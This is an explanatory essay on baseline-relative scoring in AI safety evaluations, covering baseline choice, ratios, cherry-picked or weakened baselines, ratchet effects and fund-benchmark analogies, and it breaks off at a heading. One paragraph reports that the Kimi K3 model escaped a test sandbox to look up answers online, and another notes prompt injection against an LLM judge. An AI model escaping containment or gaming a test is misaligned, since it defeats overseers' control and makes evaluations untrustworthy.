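# Baseline-Relative Scoring in AI Safety Evaluations and How It Can Be Exploited

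## What does it mean to score an AI system against a baseline?

Baseline-relative scoring means judging an AI system by comparing it with a baseline, such as an older model, a rival's model, people working without AI, or the world as it stood at some date. The result is a relative score, such as "less capable of hacking than the last version" or "no more dangerous than what people can already download". Developers and outside evaluators use relative scores when they report on a model's safety and when they decide whether to release it. A change in either the system's result or the baseline's result changes the relative score.

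A release from October 2026 shows how much the choice of baseline matters. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro as an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download and run its files. Nobody can recall such a model once people have copied it, so Moonshot first removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how the company measured the effect. An AI agent received the source code of a program with a recently disclosed flaw (the Linux kernel was one target), the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the agent's choosing. A version trained on the full data solved 90.5% of these tasks, and the released version solved 81.0%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives two more results on the same test, for the predecessor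 Kimi K3 and for an open model from the rival company DeepSeek.

| Kimi K3.1 Pro (81.0%) compared with | Baseline's score | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model without the data removal | 90.5% | −9.5 points | 0.90 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | −4.7 points | 0.95 |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% | +47.7 points | 2.43 |

So the same model scores 9.5 points lower on hacking than its unfiltered version and almost 48 points higher than the model it succeeds. The news coverage led with the reduction. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) opens with it and mentions near the end that the new model still outperforms the old one. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with a much larger amount of further training. On these figures, that training would have added 57.2 points of hacking ability, and removing the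 data reversed about a sixth of that gain.

AI researchers usually call a set of tasks like Moonshot's a "benchmark". In finance, a benchmark is the market index against which investors judge a fund's return, so it is a baseline. From here on, "test" means the tasks an AI system attempts for a score, and "benchmark index" means the market index.

### Difference, ratio, win rate and rank

Evaluators state relative scores in four forms, and the choice of form can change the reader's impression almost as much as the choice of baseline. A difference subtracts the baseline from the score (81.0 − 33.3 = 47.7 percentage points). A ratio divides the score by the baseline (81.0 / 33.3 = 2.43), so K3.1 Pro solves nearly two and a half times as many tasks as K3. Ratios depend on whether one counts successes or failures. Removing the data cut the model's hacking successes by about 10% (81.0 / 90.5 =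 0.90) but doubled its failures, from 9.5% of tasks to 19.0%. A company could therefore advertise its filter by truthfully saying that the released model fails at hacking twice as often.

A win rate measures how often one system does better than another on the same tasks, and it is hard to interpret without knowing how ties are counted. Take 100 tasks, of which K3.1 Pro solves 81 and K3 solves 33. If K3 solves nothing that K3.1 Pro misses, K3.1 Pro wins 48 tasks, loses none and ties on 52. Its win rate is then 100% if the evaluator drops the ties, or 74% if each tie counts as half a win. If the two models' successes are instead unrelated, K3 solves a few tasks that K3.1 Pro misses, and the win rate without ties falls to about 90%. The win rate with half-credit for ties stays at 74%, because when every task is either solved or failed, it always equals one half plus half the difference between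 the models' solve rates.

Rank is the crudest of the four. K3.1 Pro ranks second in hacking ability among the three released open models in the table, but it would also have ranked second with a score of 34% or 85%.

### What to compare with

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, lists four baselines in use for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models): human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. Moonshot used a fifth, an unfiltered version of the same model. Each of these comparisons bears on a different question.

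When people are the baseline, an evaluation tests either whether a system can do what people do unaided or, in what researchers call an uplift trial, how much better people do a task with the system than without it. The result depends heavily on which people are chosen. A model can beat students and lose to specialists on the same tasks, and the term "human level" doesn't distinguish between the two groups. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that human baselines need to be more rigorous and transparent before comparisons between people and AI mean much, and they provide a reporting checklist.

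Comparing today's risk with the risk at a fixed date shows how much AI has changed it since then. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* defines a pre-AI baseline as a world without modern AI, such as one with only 2023-level technology, and a post-AI baseline as one that includes the riskiest models already available. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes one way to construct a baseline without AI. Modellers write out a harm scenario step by step and estimate each quantity in it as if no language models existed, using historical frequencies, past incidents and expert review. They then calculate how much risk language models add. This method is harder to apply to loss of control, where an AI system escapes human direction, because a world without AI has no such risk to estimate.

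Another weakness of a fixed date is that threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) points out. (The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.) If criminals become better organised between 2023 and 2026, a comparison with 2023 will count some of their progress as an effect of the model.

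The developer's previous model is the most convenient baseline because the developer already has it and can run the same tests on it. The comparison shows what an upgrade changes. For example, users who switch from K3 to K3.1 Pro get a far stronger hacking tool, regardless of what the filter did. But the comparison can't show that the older model was acceptable. Constantin reports that K3 had drawn scrutiny in August 2026 after it escaped a test's sandbox (the sealed environment meant to contain it) to look up the answers online.

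When the baseline is a rival's model, the evaluation measures what a release adds to the capabilities people can already get. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends this comparison for open-weight models, on the grounds that a model which only repeats cheap and accessible capabilities adds little risk, and notes that most current evaluations don't make it systematically. Moonshot relied on this kind of argument when it said that it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and that K3.1 Pro remained behind proprietary models that had been public for at least three months. That standard is relative despite the word "absolute", because the best existing model defines the frontier, which moves when somebody releases a better one. Several developers' policies go further and let them relax their own safeguards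 when a rival's comparable model has weaker ones.

The unfiltered version of K3.1 Pro serves the narrower purpose of showing what one safeguard does. It comes closest to a controlled experiment, provided the two versions differ in nothing else. AsiaOne calls it only "a similar version", so they may differ slightly in other ways. Maier calls the comparison rare and would like other developers to publish the same thing, but adds that 81% on real exploit tasks is high for a model that anyone can download. That seems right. The 9.5-point difference is decent evidence that the filter works, but it doesn't show whether the filter works well enough.

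### Why evaluators compare at all

A system's absolute risk is the total risk it poses, and its marginal risk is the risk it adds beyond a stated baseline. Absolute risk is the simpler concept because it involves no comparison with other systems. Some industries set limits on absolute risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites the American aviation standard, under which failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should be no more likely than one in a billion per flight hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable.

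Nobody can verify such numbers by observation alone. If a system runs for *n* hours without a failure, an observer can say with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n* per hour, so confirming a limit of one in a billion would take about three billion hours without a failure. Nuclear engineers often work from the historical failure rates of components instead. AI developers have no comparable record, and according to the Frontier Model Forum their estimates are mostly qualitative or based on expert opinion. Test scores don't provide a probability of harm either. K3.1 Pro's 81% measures a capability, and converting it into a probability of harm would require knowing who will use the model, against what targets and with what defences in place. Williams and colleagues defend marginal risk for this reason. They argue that catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on context,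 but that a comparison can still be informative when the absolute probabilities are uncertain.

Scoring against a baseline can also cancel statistical bias in the test. Suppose a test overstates every model's ability by the same amount *e*, perhaps because the hints make its tasks easier than real attacks. A system with true ability *A* then scores *A* + *e*, a baseline with true ability *B* scores *B* + *e*, and the difference is *A* − *B* for any value of *e*. If the test instead inflates every score by the same factor, the ratio of the scores is correct but the difference isn't.

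Giving both systems the same tasks also reduces chance error. Suppose Moonshot's test had 200 tasks. If the filtered and unfiltered versions each attempted a separate random set of 200, the 9.5-point difference would have a standard error of about 3.5 points. If both attempted the same 200, and the filtered version solved only tasks that the unfiltered one also solved, the standard error would be about 2.1 points.

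This only works if the error is the same on both sides. It probably was for Moonshot's two versions of one model on one test. The announcement's comparisons with rivals are less reliable. Maier notes that Moonshot ran Kimi at maximum reasoning effort and took competitors' scores from public leaderboards, other companies' documents and its own runs. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4%. A difference in set-up could plausibly produce a gap of that size or hide a larger one.

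Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MARIA*, build a whole method on comparison. They define marginal risk as

MR = R_new − R_baseline

where R is a list of nine separate quantities, among them safety, security, fairness and cost, and a positive result means added risk. Their starting point is that evaluators often have no correct answers to score against. Sometimes nobody can know them: a court never observes what a detained defendant would have done on bail. Sometimes they arrive years late or cost too much expert time, and sometimes an organisation could collect them and would rather not. MARIA therefore relies on things a computer can measure without an answer key, such as how steady each system's output is when someone repeats or rewords the input, how each performs on capability tests, and which one wins in structured games between them. One system counts as better overall only if it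 is no worse on any chosen measure and better on at least one. Otherwise the evaluators declare the two incomparable, which is a more honest outcome than a weighted average would give.

Chen and colleagues tried part of the method on an organisation where two people score each application from 1 to 5, and a third is called in when their scores are too far apart. The proposed change was to replace one of the two with a language model. The people and the model each scored consistently on repetition, but at systematically different levels, and the model agreed with people less than people agreed with each other. The model may also have slightly favoured large vendors, and using it exposed the process to prompt injection, in which an applicant plants text that the model takes as an instruction. These findings are useful for deciding whether to change the process, but they don't show whether either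 arrangement picks the right applications, because the study assumes that the human pair's level of risk is tolerable. The method estimates only the change in risk, MR, so it doesn't need the baseline's risk, but calculating the new system's total risk does, since R_new = R_baseline + MR.

European transport regulation has a rule with the same structure, called GAMAB, from the French *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("globally at least as good"). Williams and colleagues describe it as requiring that a new system be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art, so in the notation above, MR must be zero or less. The rule is attractive where the public has lived with the existing system for decades and broadly accepts its risks, which is usually true of railways but can't be true of a three-month-old AI model.

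GAMAB and MARIA also suit cases where one system replaces another. When a railway replaces its signalling system, passengers face the new system's risk instead of the old one's, so subtracting one from the other gives the change in their risk. Releasing K3.1 Pro doesn't remove any other model from use. The risk it adds is the risk in a world with K3.1 Pro minus the risk in the same world without it, and subtracting DeepSeek's score from Moonshot's does not measure that difference.

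Developers must choose a baseline when they write a safety framework, a published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from their models. Anthropic and OpenAI published early ones in late 2023, and Williams and colleagues counted thirteen organisations with one by October 2025. Most use if-then rules, which require the developer to assess a model further or add safeguards before going ahead if the model reaches a stated capability. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviewed these policies and found that developers do not consistently specify which baseline they use. This matters because a model that gives an attacker much more help than 2023 technology, but almost no more than last month's open models, may need new safeguards under a pre-AI baseline and none under a post-AI one.

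## How can a relative score improve when the system does not?

Suppose a developer tests its chatbot on a set of dangerous requests, and the chatbot gives harmful answers to 10% of them. A rival's chatbot, which serves as the baseline, gives harmful answers to 12%. A year later, the figures are 11% for the developer's new version and 18% for the rival's. The developer can truthfully announce that its lead has grown from 2 percentage points to 7, although its own chatbot has got worse.

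| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Effect on the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's chatbot | 10% | 11% | −1 point |
| Rival's chatbot (baseline) | 12% | 18% | +6 points |
| Lead (baseline minus developer) | 2 points | 7 points | +5 points |

The arithmetic follows an identity, which holds for any set of numbers:

change in relative score = own effect + baseline effect

The own effect is the part of the change that comes from the system under judgment, here −1. The baseline effect is the part that comes from the baseline, here +6. If *S* is the system's harmful-answer rate and *B* the baseline's, the lead is *B* − *S*, and any change in the lead is the change in *B* minus the change in *S*. (Ratios and win rates are harder to split, because the two changes interact.)

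The identity shows whose score changed, but not why. The rival may have released a worse model, the developer may have chosen a different rival for comparison, or the evaluators may have found better ways to trick chatbots into answering. These are all examples of baseline drift, a change over time in the baseline, or in how evaluators measure it, that shifts the relative score.

Whether the developer's chatbot improved depends on why the rival's score rose. Suppose the rival's chatbot was the same model in both years, and the evaluators had switched to stronger attacks. The rise from 12% to 18% then measures how much harder the test became. If the new attacks would also have added 6 points to the score of the developer's old version, that version would have scored 16%, and the new version's 11% is an improvement of 5 points. The same four numbers are therefore consistent with a chatbot that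 got 1 point worse or 5 points better.

### Filtering out shared luck

Economists encountered this problem when studying how to set pay. An employer usually can't observe how hard someone works, only a result that depends on both effort and luck. Holmström (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, asked when an employer should judge one worker against others. He concluded that the others' results are useful only for the information they carry about the worker's own effort, and that competition has no value in itself.

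Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), sets out the reasoning. It models a worker's result as *x* = *e* + *ε*, where *e* is effort and *ε* is everything outside the worker's control. Under what Holmström calls the informativeness principle, a second measurement improves the pay contract if and only if it adds information about what the worker did. Another worker's sales figures can add such information even though the first worker has no influence over them. If both sell in the same market, the second worker's bad year is evidence that the market was bad.

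A comparison also adds the other worker's private luck, so it can make the measure noisier. Suppose shared luck has a standard deviation of 6 points, each worker's private luck has one of 3, and the second worker's effort is steady. Chance then gives the first worker's raw result a standard deviation of √(36 + 9) = 6.7 points. Subtracting the second worker's result removes the shared luck but adds that worker's private luck, which leaves √(9 + 9) = 4.2 points. If shared luck has a standard deviation of only 2 points, the figure for the raw result falls to √(4 + 9) = 3.6 while the figure for the difference stays at 4.2, so the employer would do better to use the raw result.

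This is also the strongest argument for relative scores in AI safety, because new attack methods, like a biased test, can affect every model at once. But it holds only if nobody picks the baseline to get a particular result, reports only the good years or interferes with the other worker. Each of these skews the score in one party's favour, as do two features of how the score is calculated.

### Picking the most flattering baseline

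If several rival chatbots all have the same true harmful-answer rate of 12%, an evaluator who tests each with 400 random requests will still measure somewhat different rates, with a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. A developer who compares its own system with the rival that scored worst will, on average, overstate its lead.

If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the average gain is about 0.85 standard deviations when the developer picks from three baselines and 1.16 when it picks from five. With 400 requests per baseline, the gains are 1.4 and 1.9 points. No simple formula gives these averages for every number of baselines. *Optimizing for Rotisserie Fantasy Basketball* (2025) uses the tables that Teichroew published in 1956, which cover up to 20.

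The effect doesn't depend on the normal distribution. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) gives a short proof that the best of two or more independent scores from the same distribution has a higher expected value than a typical one whenever the scores vary at all. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (2026) collects the known worst cases. Converted into standard deviations of a single score, they are:

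| Baselines to pick from | Average gain, normal errors | Largest possible, independent errors from one distribution | Largest possible, any errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 1.41 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.06 | 3.00 |

Testing every baseline on the same requests usually reduces the gain, because the baselines then share some of the error. If the correlation between any two errors is 0.5, the figures for normally distributed errors shrink by about 30%.

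An outside reader can use the same numbers as a check. *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics* (2023) offers this kind of check to statisticians who try many models and keep the best. It estimates how far the best model would appear to beat a baseline if none of the models were really better, so that they can compare the observed advantage with that estimate. Similarly, if a developer had five equally good rivals to choose from, a reader should expect an apparent lead of 1.9 points even from a system that is no better than those rivals. The reader can make this check only if they know about all five.

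Real differences between rivals probably matter more than noise, because a developer can pick a bad rival as its baseline. If the five rivals' true rates have a standard deviation of 4 points, the average gain from picking the worst-looking one rises from 1.9 points to about 5. Developers have this choice because, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, organisations have no common baseline for marginal risk.

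The choice of baseline also changes results when no one is trying to make a system look better. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) studied tests in which one AI model judges whether a system's answer is better than a baseline's. They ranked 22 models by this method, using each as the baseline in turn, and compared the rankings with one based on human votes. Depending on the judge, the correlation with the human ranking was 0.18 to 0.31 lower with the worst baseline than with the best. Switching from the best judge to the worst lowered the correlation by about 0.18.

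The strongest and weakest models made the worst baselines. OpenAI's o3, the strongest of the 22, beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 requests, so those comparisons couldn't be used to tell which of the others was better. A very weak baseline is also uninformative, because if a developer compares its chatbot with one that answers nearly every dangerous request, almost any chatbot will win almost every time.

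### Claiming the gains and explaining away the losses

A developer that announces every improvement and blames every decline on the test will build up credit from noise alone. If a system hasn't changed and the error in its measured change is normal, with mean zero and standard deviation *σ*, then counting gains in full and losses as zero gives an average credit of *σ*/√(2π), or about 0.4*σ*, per release. If *σ* is 2 points, the average credit is about 0.8 points per release, or 8 points over ten releases.

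Some tests build this into their scoring. *FML-bench* (2026) measures how well AI agents improve the code of machine-learning projects, and computes

score = max(0, (agent's result − baseline's result) / (best possible − worst possible))

so that an agent that makes the code worse gets zero instead of a negative score. The rule is defensible there, because a researcher who dislikes the agent's code can go back to the original and lose nothing. It would be much harder to defend for a chatbot already in public use, where people have received the harmful answers. *FML-bench* also reports how often each agent beats the others on the raw results, which the zero floor doesn't affect.

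A developer can expect more credit on a noisier test, because the credit grows with the error. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, re-ran nine mathematical reasoning models 20 times each, changing only the random seed (the number that sets a model's random choices). The standard deviation of a model's score was between 5 and 15 percentage points, and was largest on the small tests. One of these, AIME'24, has only 30 questions, so a single answer moves the score by 3.3 points. At 0.4*σ*, a developer who runs such a test once and counts only gains can expect 2 to 6 points of credit without any improvement in the model. Averaging ten runs, the minimum that Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend, cuts the error from random seeds to about a third.

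Hochlehnert and colleagues re-tested several small models whose makers had reported gains from further training. On AIME'24, the improvements fell entirely within the range by which the original model's score varied by chance.

Even without noise, a developer can report improvements if the system's performance goes up and down. Suppose a chatbot's harmful-answer rate over five releases is 10%, 13%, 10%, 13% and 10%, and the developer compares each release with the one before. The developer can announce a 3-point improvement twice, even though the last release is no better than the first.

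### Weakening the baseline, or not trying very hard with it

In the identity, a point gained by improving the system counts as much as a point gained by damaging the baseline. Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, studied how this affects people who compete for rewards at work. In a simple version, two workers compete for a promotion, and each can raise their own output through effort or lower the other's through sabotage. Only the gap between their outputs decides who wins, so adding a unit to one's own output raises the chance of promotion as much as removing a unit from the other's, and each worker will use whatever mixture of effort and sabotage is easiest. The firm wants only the effort, so Lazear proposed narrowing the gap between the winner's and the loser's pay, which weakens the motive for sabotage but also weakens the motive to work.

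Gibbons and Murphy, in *Relative Performance Evaluation for Chief Executive Officers*, note that workers may also be tempted to agree among themselves to take it easy, or to apply for jobs where their colleagues are inept. Applying for such jobs is a way of choosing the baseline.

Evidence suggests that companies act on such incentives. ECGI's *Costly sabotage* describes a study by Bloomfield, Bourveau and colleagues of firms whose executives earn more when they outperform a named group of rivals. These firms hired away significantly more employees from the rivals in the group, especially skilled, long-serving ones. The increase began right after a rival joined the group, which makes it harder to attribute to an industry-wide trend. According to VoxEU's *Relative performance evaluation, sabotage, and collusion*, only about 57% of S&P 500 companies use any relative pay incentives, which is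 surprisingly few given how well such incentives filter out luck. The risk of sabotage is one possible explanation.

An AI developer can rarely damage a rival's model, though an AI agent with access to the baseline's code or data might be able to. But the developer often runs the baseline's test itself, so it can improve its relative safety score just by attacking the baseline harder than its own model. Suppose two identical chatbots each give a harmful answer to any request 2% of the time. If the evaluator tries each request once on the developer's chatbot, it fails on 2% of requests. If the evaluator tries each request ten times on the baseline and counts any harmful answer as a failure, the baseline fails on 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, of them. The developer then reports a 16-point lead over an identical chatbot.

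The best evidence on unequal effort comes from research on capabilities, where a baseline that performs badly makes a new method look better. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) reviewed attempts to use machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow and related problems faster than standard methods do. They judged that 60 of the 76 articles claiming success (79%) had used a weak baseline. Two mistakes were common. One was comparing a fast, less accurate machine-learning method with a standard method set to high accuracy, when lowering that accuracy would have made the standard method much faster. McGreivy and Hakim note that such a comparison can make a method appear orders of magnitude faster than itself. The other mistake was using an inefficient standard method when far better ones existed.

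McGreivy and Hakim then re-tested ten of the claims against stronger baselines, and the standard method did better in seven. The articles with fair comparisons also tended to report smaller gains. This can happen without dishonesty, because researchers spend months improving their own method, have no particular reason to spend as long on the baseline, and find it easier to publish a success.

Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, looked for the same problem in 36 prediction tasks, each from a study in a leading scientific journal that had proposed a new deep-learning method. They asked an AI model, Claude Opus 5, to write a reasonable baseline for each task that ran within 30 minutes and used no pretrained models. On 12 of the 36 tasks, the baseline matched or beat the published method, which would therefore have shown no lead over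 it. The median baseline closed 95.5% of the gap between a trivial guess and the published score. These results are slightly weaker than they look, because the model had access to the published score for most tasks, and nearly a third of the working baselines used a neural-network toolkit, so calling them all "simple" is generous.

Sometimes the under-tested baseline is an earlier version of the same system. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers that claimed to improve language models' reasoning by reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs. One paper reported that training with random rewards raised a model's score on a mathematics test by 21.4 points. But it scored the model at 49% before training, and Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured the same model at 64.3% on the same questions. Measured from the higher starting score, the gain is about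 6 points.

A commenter on *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM-RL claims* objected that the better test set-up might have raised the trained model's score by 15 points too. In that case the gain would be real and the baseline effect would be zero. The post's reply agreed that someone should run both models on one set-up, but said the trained models apparently hadn't been released. The commenter settled on a narrower point, which seems right to me. The papers give too little evidence for their claims, but the criticism doesn't prove those claims false.

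### Small denominators

When a relative score is a ratio, a small change in the baseline can change the score a lot. Suppose a chatbot's harmful-answer rate stays at 1% while the baseline model's rises from 2% to 4%. The ratio of the chatbot's rate to the baseline's falls from 0.50 to 0.25. If the rates had started at 20% and 40%, the same 2-point rise in the baseline would have lowered the ratio only from 0.50 to 0.48. In general, if the chatbot's rate is *S* and the baseline's is *B*, the effect of a small change in *B* is proportional to *S*/*B*², so it grows quickly as *B* approaches zero. Safety tests often produce rates near zero. On a test of 500 requests, one harmful answer gives a rate of 0.2%, and a second doubles it.

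Noise in a ratio's denominator also doesn't average out. Suppose a developer's chatbot and the baseline chatbot both have a true failure rate of 2%, and the developer advertises the baseline's rate divided by its own chatbot's. If the test measures the baseline correctly but measures the developer's chatbot at 1% half the time and 3% the other half, the advertised figure is either 2 or 0.67. The average is 1.33, so the developer's chatbot appears on average to be a third safer than the baseline.

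*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating any increase in risk in absolute terms, on the grounds that 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more from shark attacks. A 5% increase means 50,000 more deaths a year if the cause kills a million people annually, but only half a death if it kills ten. In the opening example, the developer could have used the ratio to say that its chatbot used to give 17% fewer harmful answers than its rival's and now gives 39% fewer. Both figures are correct, but a reader could not tell from either that users now get one more harmful answer per hundred dangerous requests.

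### Letting the baseline move with each release

Suppose a rule allows a release if it adds no more than 5% to the risk of the previous model. If each release uses the full allowance, the risk after *n* releases is 1.05ⁿ times the original, or 2.08 times after fifteen. Compounding explains only part of this increase, since adding 5% of the original risk fifteen times would still bring it to 1.75 times the original. Most of the increase occurs because the baseline moves with each release, so earlier increases no longer count against the limit. If the rule compared every release with the first model, the risk could never rise more than 5% above the original.

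*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that comparing a new model with existing ones can be useful, but warns that relying on them as the baseline could easily make overall risk from AI grow exponentially. It is strictest about open-weight models, which nobody can recall if an increase in risk is discovered after release. It recommends that their release not depend on a comparison with the developer's previous open-weight model.

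Economists' best-known example of a moving baseline comes from Soviet planning. Bhaskar recounts in *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* that a factory that met or beat its target received a higher one for later years, which gave its manager a reason to hold back. In *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, Weitzman (1980) analysed the manager's choice as a trade-off between a bigger reward now and a harder target later. Suppose a factory normally makes 100 units, each year's target is the previous year's output, and the bonus rises or falls with the distance from the target. If the manager pushes output to 110 units, he earns a bonus on 10 units this year but loses the same amount next year, when output returns to 100 against a target of 110, so the extra work brings no net bonus.

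A developer that judges each model against its last one faces a similar choice. If it could cut its chatbot's harmful-answer rate from 12% to 4% in one release, it might prefer to stop at 8% and leave the rest for the next release, so that it has another improvement to report. It is unclear how strong this temptation is in practice. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) found in an experiment that people held back substantially when there was no competition in the labour market, and that competition nearly eliminated the effect. AI developers do compete, but I expect this to discourage holding back on speed and coding ability more than on safety, because customers can see when a model is slow but rarely know its harmful-answer rate.

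A risk allowance reverses the ratchet effect by rewarding bad results with an easier target. Suppose two developers start with equal risk, and each release may have up to 5% more risk than the one before. One developer adds the full 5% each time and the other adds 1%. After ten releases, the first developer's next model may have up to 1.71 times the original risk, while the second's may have only 1.16 times. Because adding less risk leads to a stricter limit, each developer has a reason to use its full allowance, much as a department spends its whole budget before the year ends.

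### When relative scoring is sound

Holmström's argument works for an AI system under three conditions: the scored party can't influence the baseline, someone sets the baseline before anyone sees the results, and the same shocks affect both the system and the baseline. The first condition removes the reward for sabotaging the baseline or testing it lazily. The second prevents the developer from picking the most favorable baseline afterward. Without the third, there are no shared shocks to filter out, and the comparison only adds the baseline's noise to the system's.

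*AI4AI-Bench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can improve the algorithms that train AI models, comes close to meeting all three. The baseline is the code that was already in the project. On tasks that involve training, it runs for the same twelve hours as the agent's version, on the same hardware and with the same evaluator. Only the source code differs, so apart from chance, a win must come from the agent's changes. The result is narrow, since beating the existing code doesn't show that an agent can match a human expert, and *AI4AI-Bench* doesn't claim that it does.

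That project also had a natural baseline, which helps. Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend using the natural baseline where there is one, such as the existing training method that a new method modifies. A developer that chooses a different baseline then has to explain why.

The second and third conditions can conflict. A score recorded in 2024 is fixed, but it doesn't reflect attacks developed since then. This problem is easier to solve in AI than in executive pay. An evaluator who still has a model's files can run that same model on today's test, whereas nobody can bring back a rival company as it was in 2024. In the opening example, doing this would show whether the chatbot got 1 point worse or 5 points better. It is harder with a commercial model, which its owner can change or withdraw.

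Even when the three conditions are met, evaluators still have to state differences in absolute terms to address small denominators, and keep the original baseline so that the allowance doesn't restart with each release.

Holmström also argues in his lecture that an employer generally shouldn't filter all the effects of oil prices out of an oil executive's pay. The executive doesn't control the price but does decide how much to invest, and those decisions should take the price into account. Similarly, a developer can't control how good attackers become, but it does decide whether to keep a model on the market once they have improved. If new attacks raise every chatbot's harmful-answer rate by 20 points, the gaps between chatbots stay the same, but a chatbot that used to answer 10% of dangerous requests now answers 30%.

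## What happens in finance when managers choose their own benchmark index?

An active mutual fund pools investors' money, and a manager decides which shares or bonds to buy. Investors can instead buy an index fund, which copies a market index such as the S&P 500 (about 500 large American companies), usually for a lower fee. The obvious way to judge a manager is therefore against an index. American funds must publish that comparison, but each fund chooses its own index. Researchers have studied how thousands of funds used this freedom, and no comparable body of evidence exists for AI developers.

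### A different index can reverse the ranking

Roll (1978), in *Ambiguity when Performance is Measured by the Securities Market Line*, imagined a contest. Each manager picks a portfolio, the judges observe its returns over several periods, and consistent winners earn the title of superior manager. The judges use a standard formula:

alpha = fund's return − [risk-free rate + beta × (index's return − risk-free rate)]

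The risk-free rate is the return on safe government debt. Beta measures how strongly the fund moves with the index, so a fund with a beta of 1.1 typically rises about 11% when the index rises 10%. Alpha is the return left over, which investors tend to attribute to skill.

If the judges simply subtracted the index's return from every fund's return, changing the index would move all the scores by the same amount and leave the ranking alone. But beta also depends on the index. Suppose the risk-free rate is 2%, an index of large companies returns 8% and an index of small companies returns 12%:

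| | Return | Beta, large-company index | Alpha, large-company index | Beta, small-company index | Alpha, small-company index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager A | 9% | 1.00 | +1.0 | 0.75 | −0.5 |
| Manager B | 11% | 1.10 | +2.4 | 1.00 | −1.0 |

B wins on the first index, which tracks large companies, but A wins on the second, which tracks small ones. B held mostly small companies in a period when small companies did well, though its return was slightly lower than theirs. B therefore looks skilled when compared with large companies but not when compared with small ones.

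Roll's critique is that no index can settle which manager performed best. If the index is efficient, meaning that no other portfolio offered a higher return for the same risk, the formula gives every manager an alpha of exactly zero. If the index is inefficient, the managers' alphas differ, but a different index can reverse their ranking. It doesn't help much that the usual indexes rise and fall together. Two indexes with a correlation of 0.9 could produce the betas in the table, and Roll (1977), in *Critique of asset pricing theory tests*, had already warned that high correlation makes the choice of index seem unimportant when it can lead to "quite different inferences".

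*The Analytics of Performance Measurement Using a Security Market Line* (Dybvig and Ross, 1985) shows that if people can really invest at the risk-free rate, an efficient portfolio must have a positive alpha even when the index is inefficient. Arbitrarily bad portfolios can have a positive alpha too, so a positive alpha proves very little, though a negative one shows that a portfolio wasn't the best available.

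Mateus, Mateus and Todorovic (2019), in *Benchmark-adjusted performance of US equity mutual funds*, show how much the index matters in practice. They took 1,281 American funds that all declared the S&P 500 as their benchmark index and followed them from 1992 to 2016. According to Morningstar, a company that classifies funds, only 36% were of the type that the S&P 500 suits. For each of the rest, Mateus and colleagues found the index that funds of its type most often used, and calculated alpha against both. About 30% of the funds in the top quarter dropped out of it when the index changed, and nearly 30% of those in the bottom quarter moved up. (This isn't quite Roll's contest, because the replacement index varied from fund to fund.)

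The S&P 500 was easier to beat by an average of 0.23 percentage points a year, but the gap varied a lot. Using it as the benchmark raised the average alpha of the top quarter of funds by 4.6 points a year in 2007–2009, whereas only 11% of the funds looked better against it in 2011–2013. A manager who declared the S&P 500 as a fund's benchmark in 2005 could not have known how much it would help or hurt the fund's measured performance.

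A more complex formula doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Many researchers use models that compare a fund with several portfolios at once, representing the whole market, small companies, cheap companies and recent winners. Cremers, Petajisto and Zitzewitz found in *Should Benchmark Indices Have Alpha?* that these models produce non-zero alphas even for the S&P 500 and the Russell 2000, an index of small companies. An index fund's manager picks no stocks, so this alpha can't come from stock-picking skill. The paper traces it mainly to the models' baselines, which give too much weight to small, cheap companies and rely on a market index that has historically been too easy to beat.

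The errors are large enough to matter. Mateus and colleagues calculated that between 1992 and 2016 the S&P 500 had an alpha of +0.33% a year and the Russell 2000 had an alpha of −1.97%. A manager who merely copied the Russell 2000 would have appeared 2.3 percentage points a year less skilful than one who copied the S&P 500.

### Declaring one index and holding another

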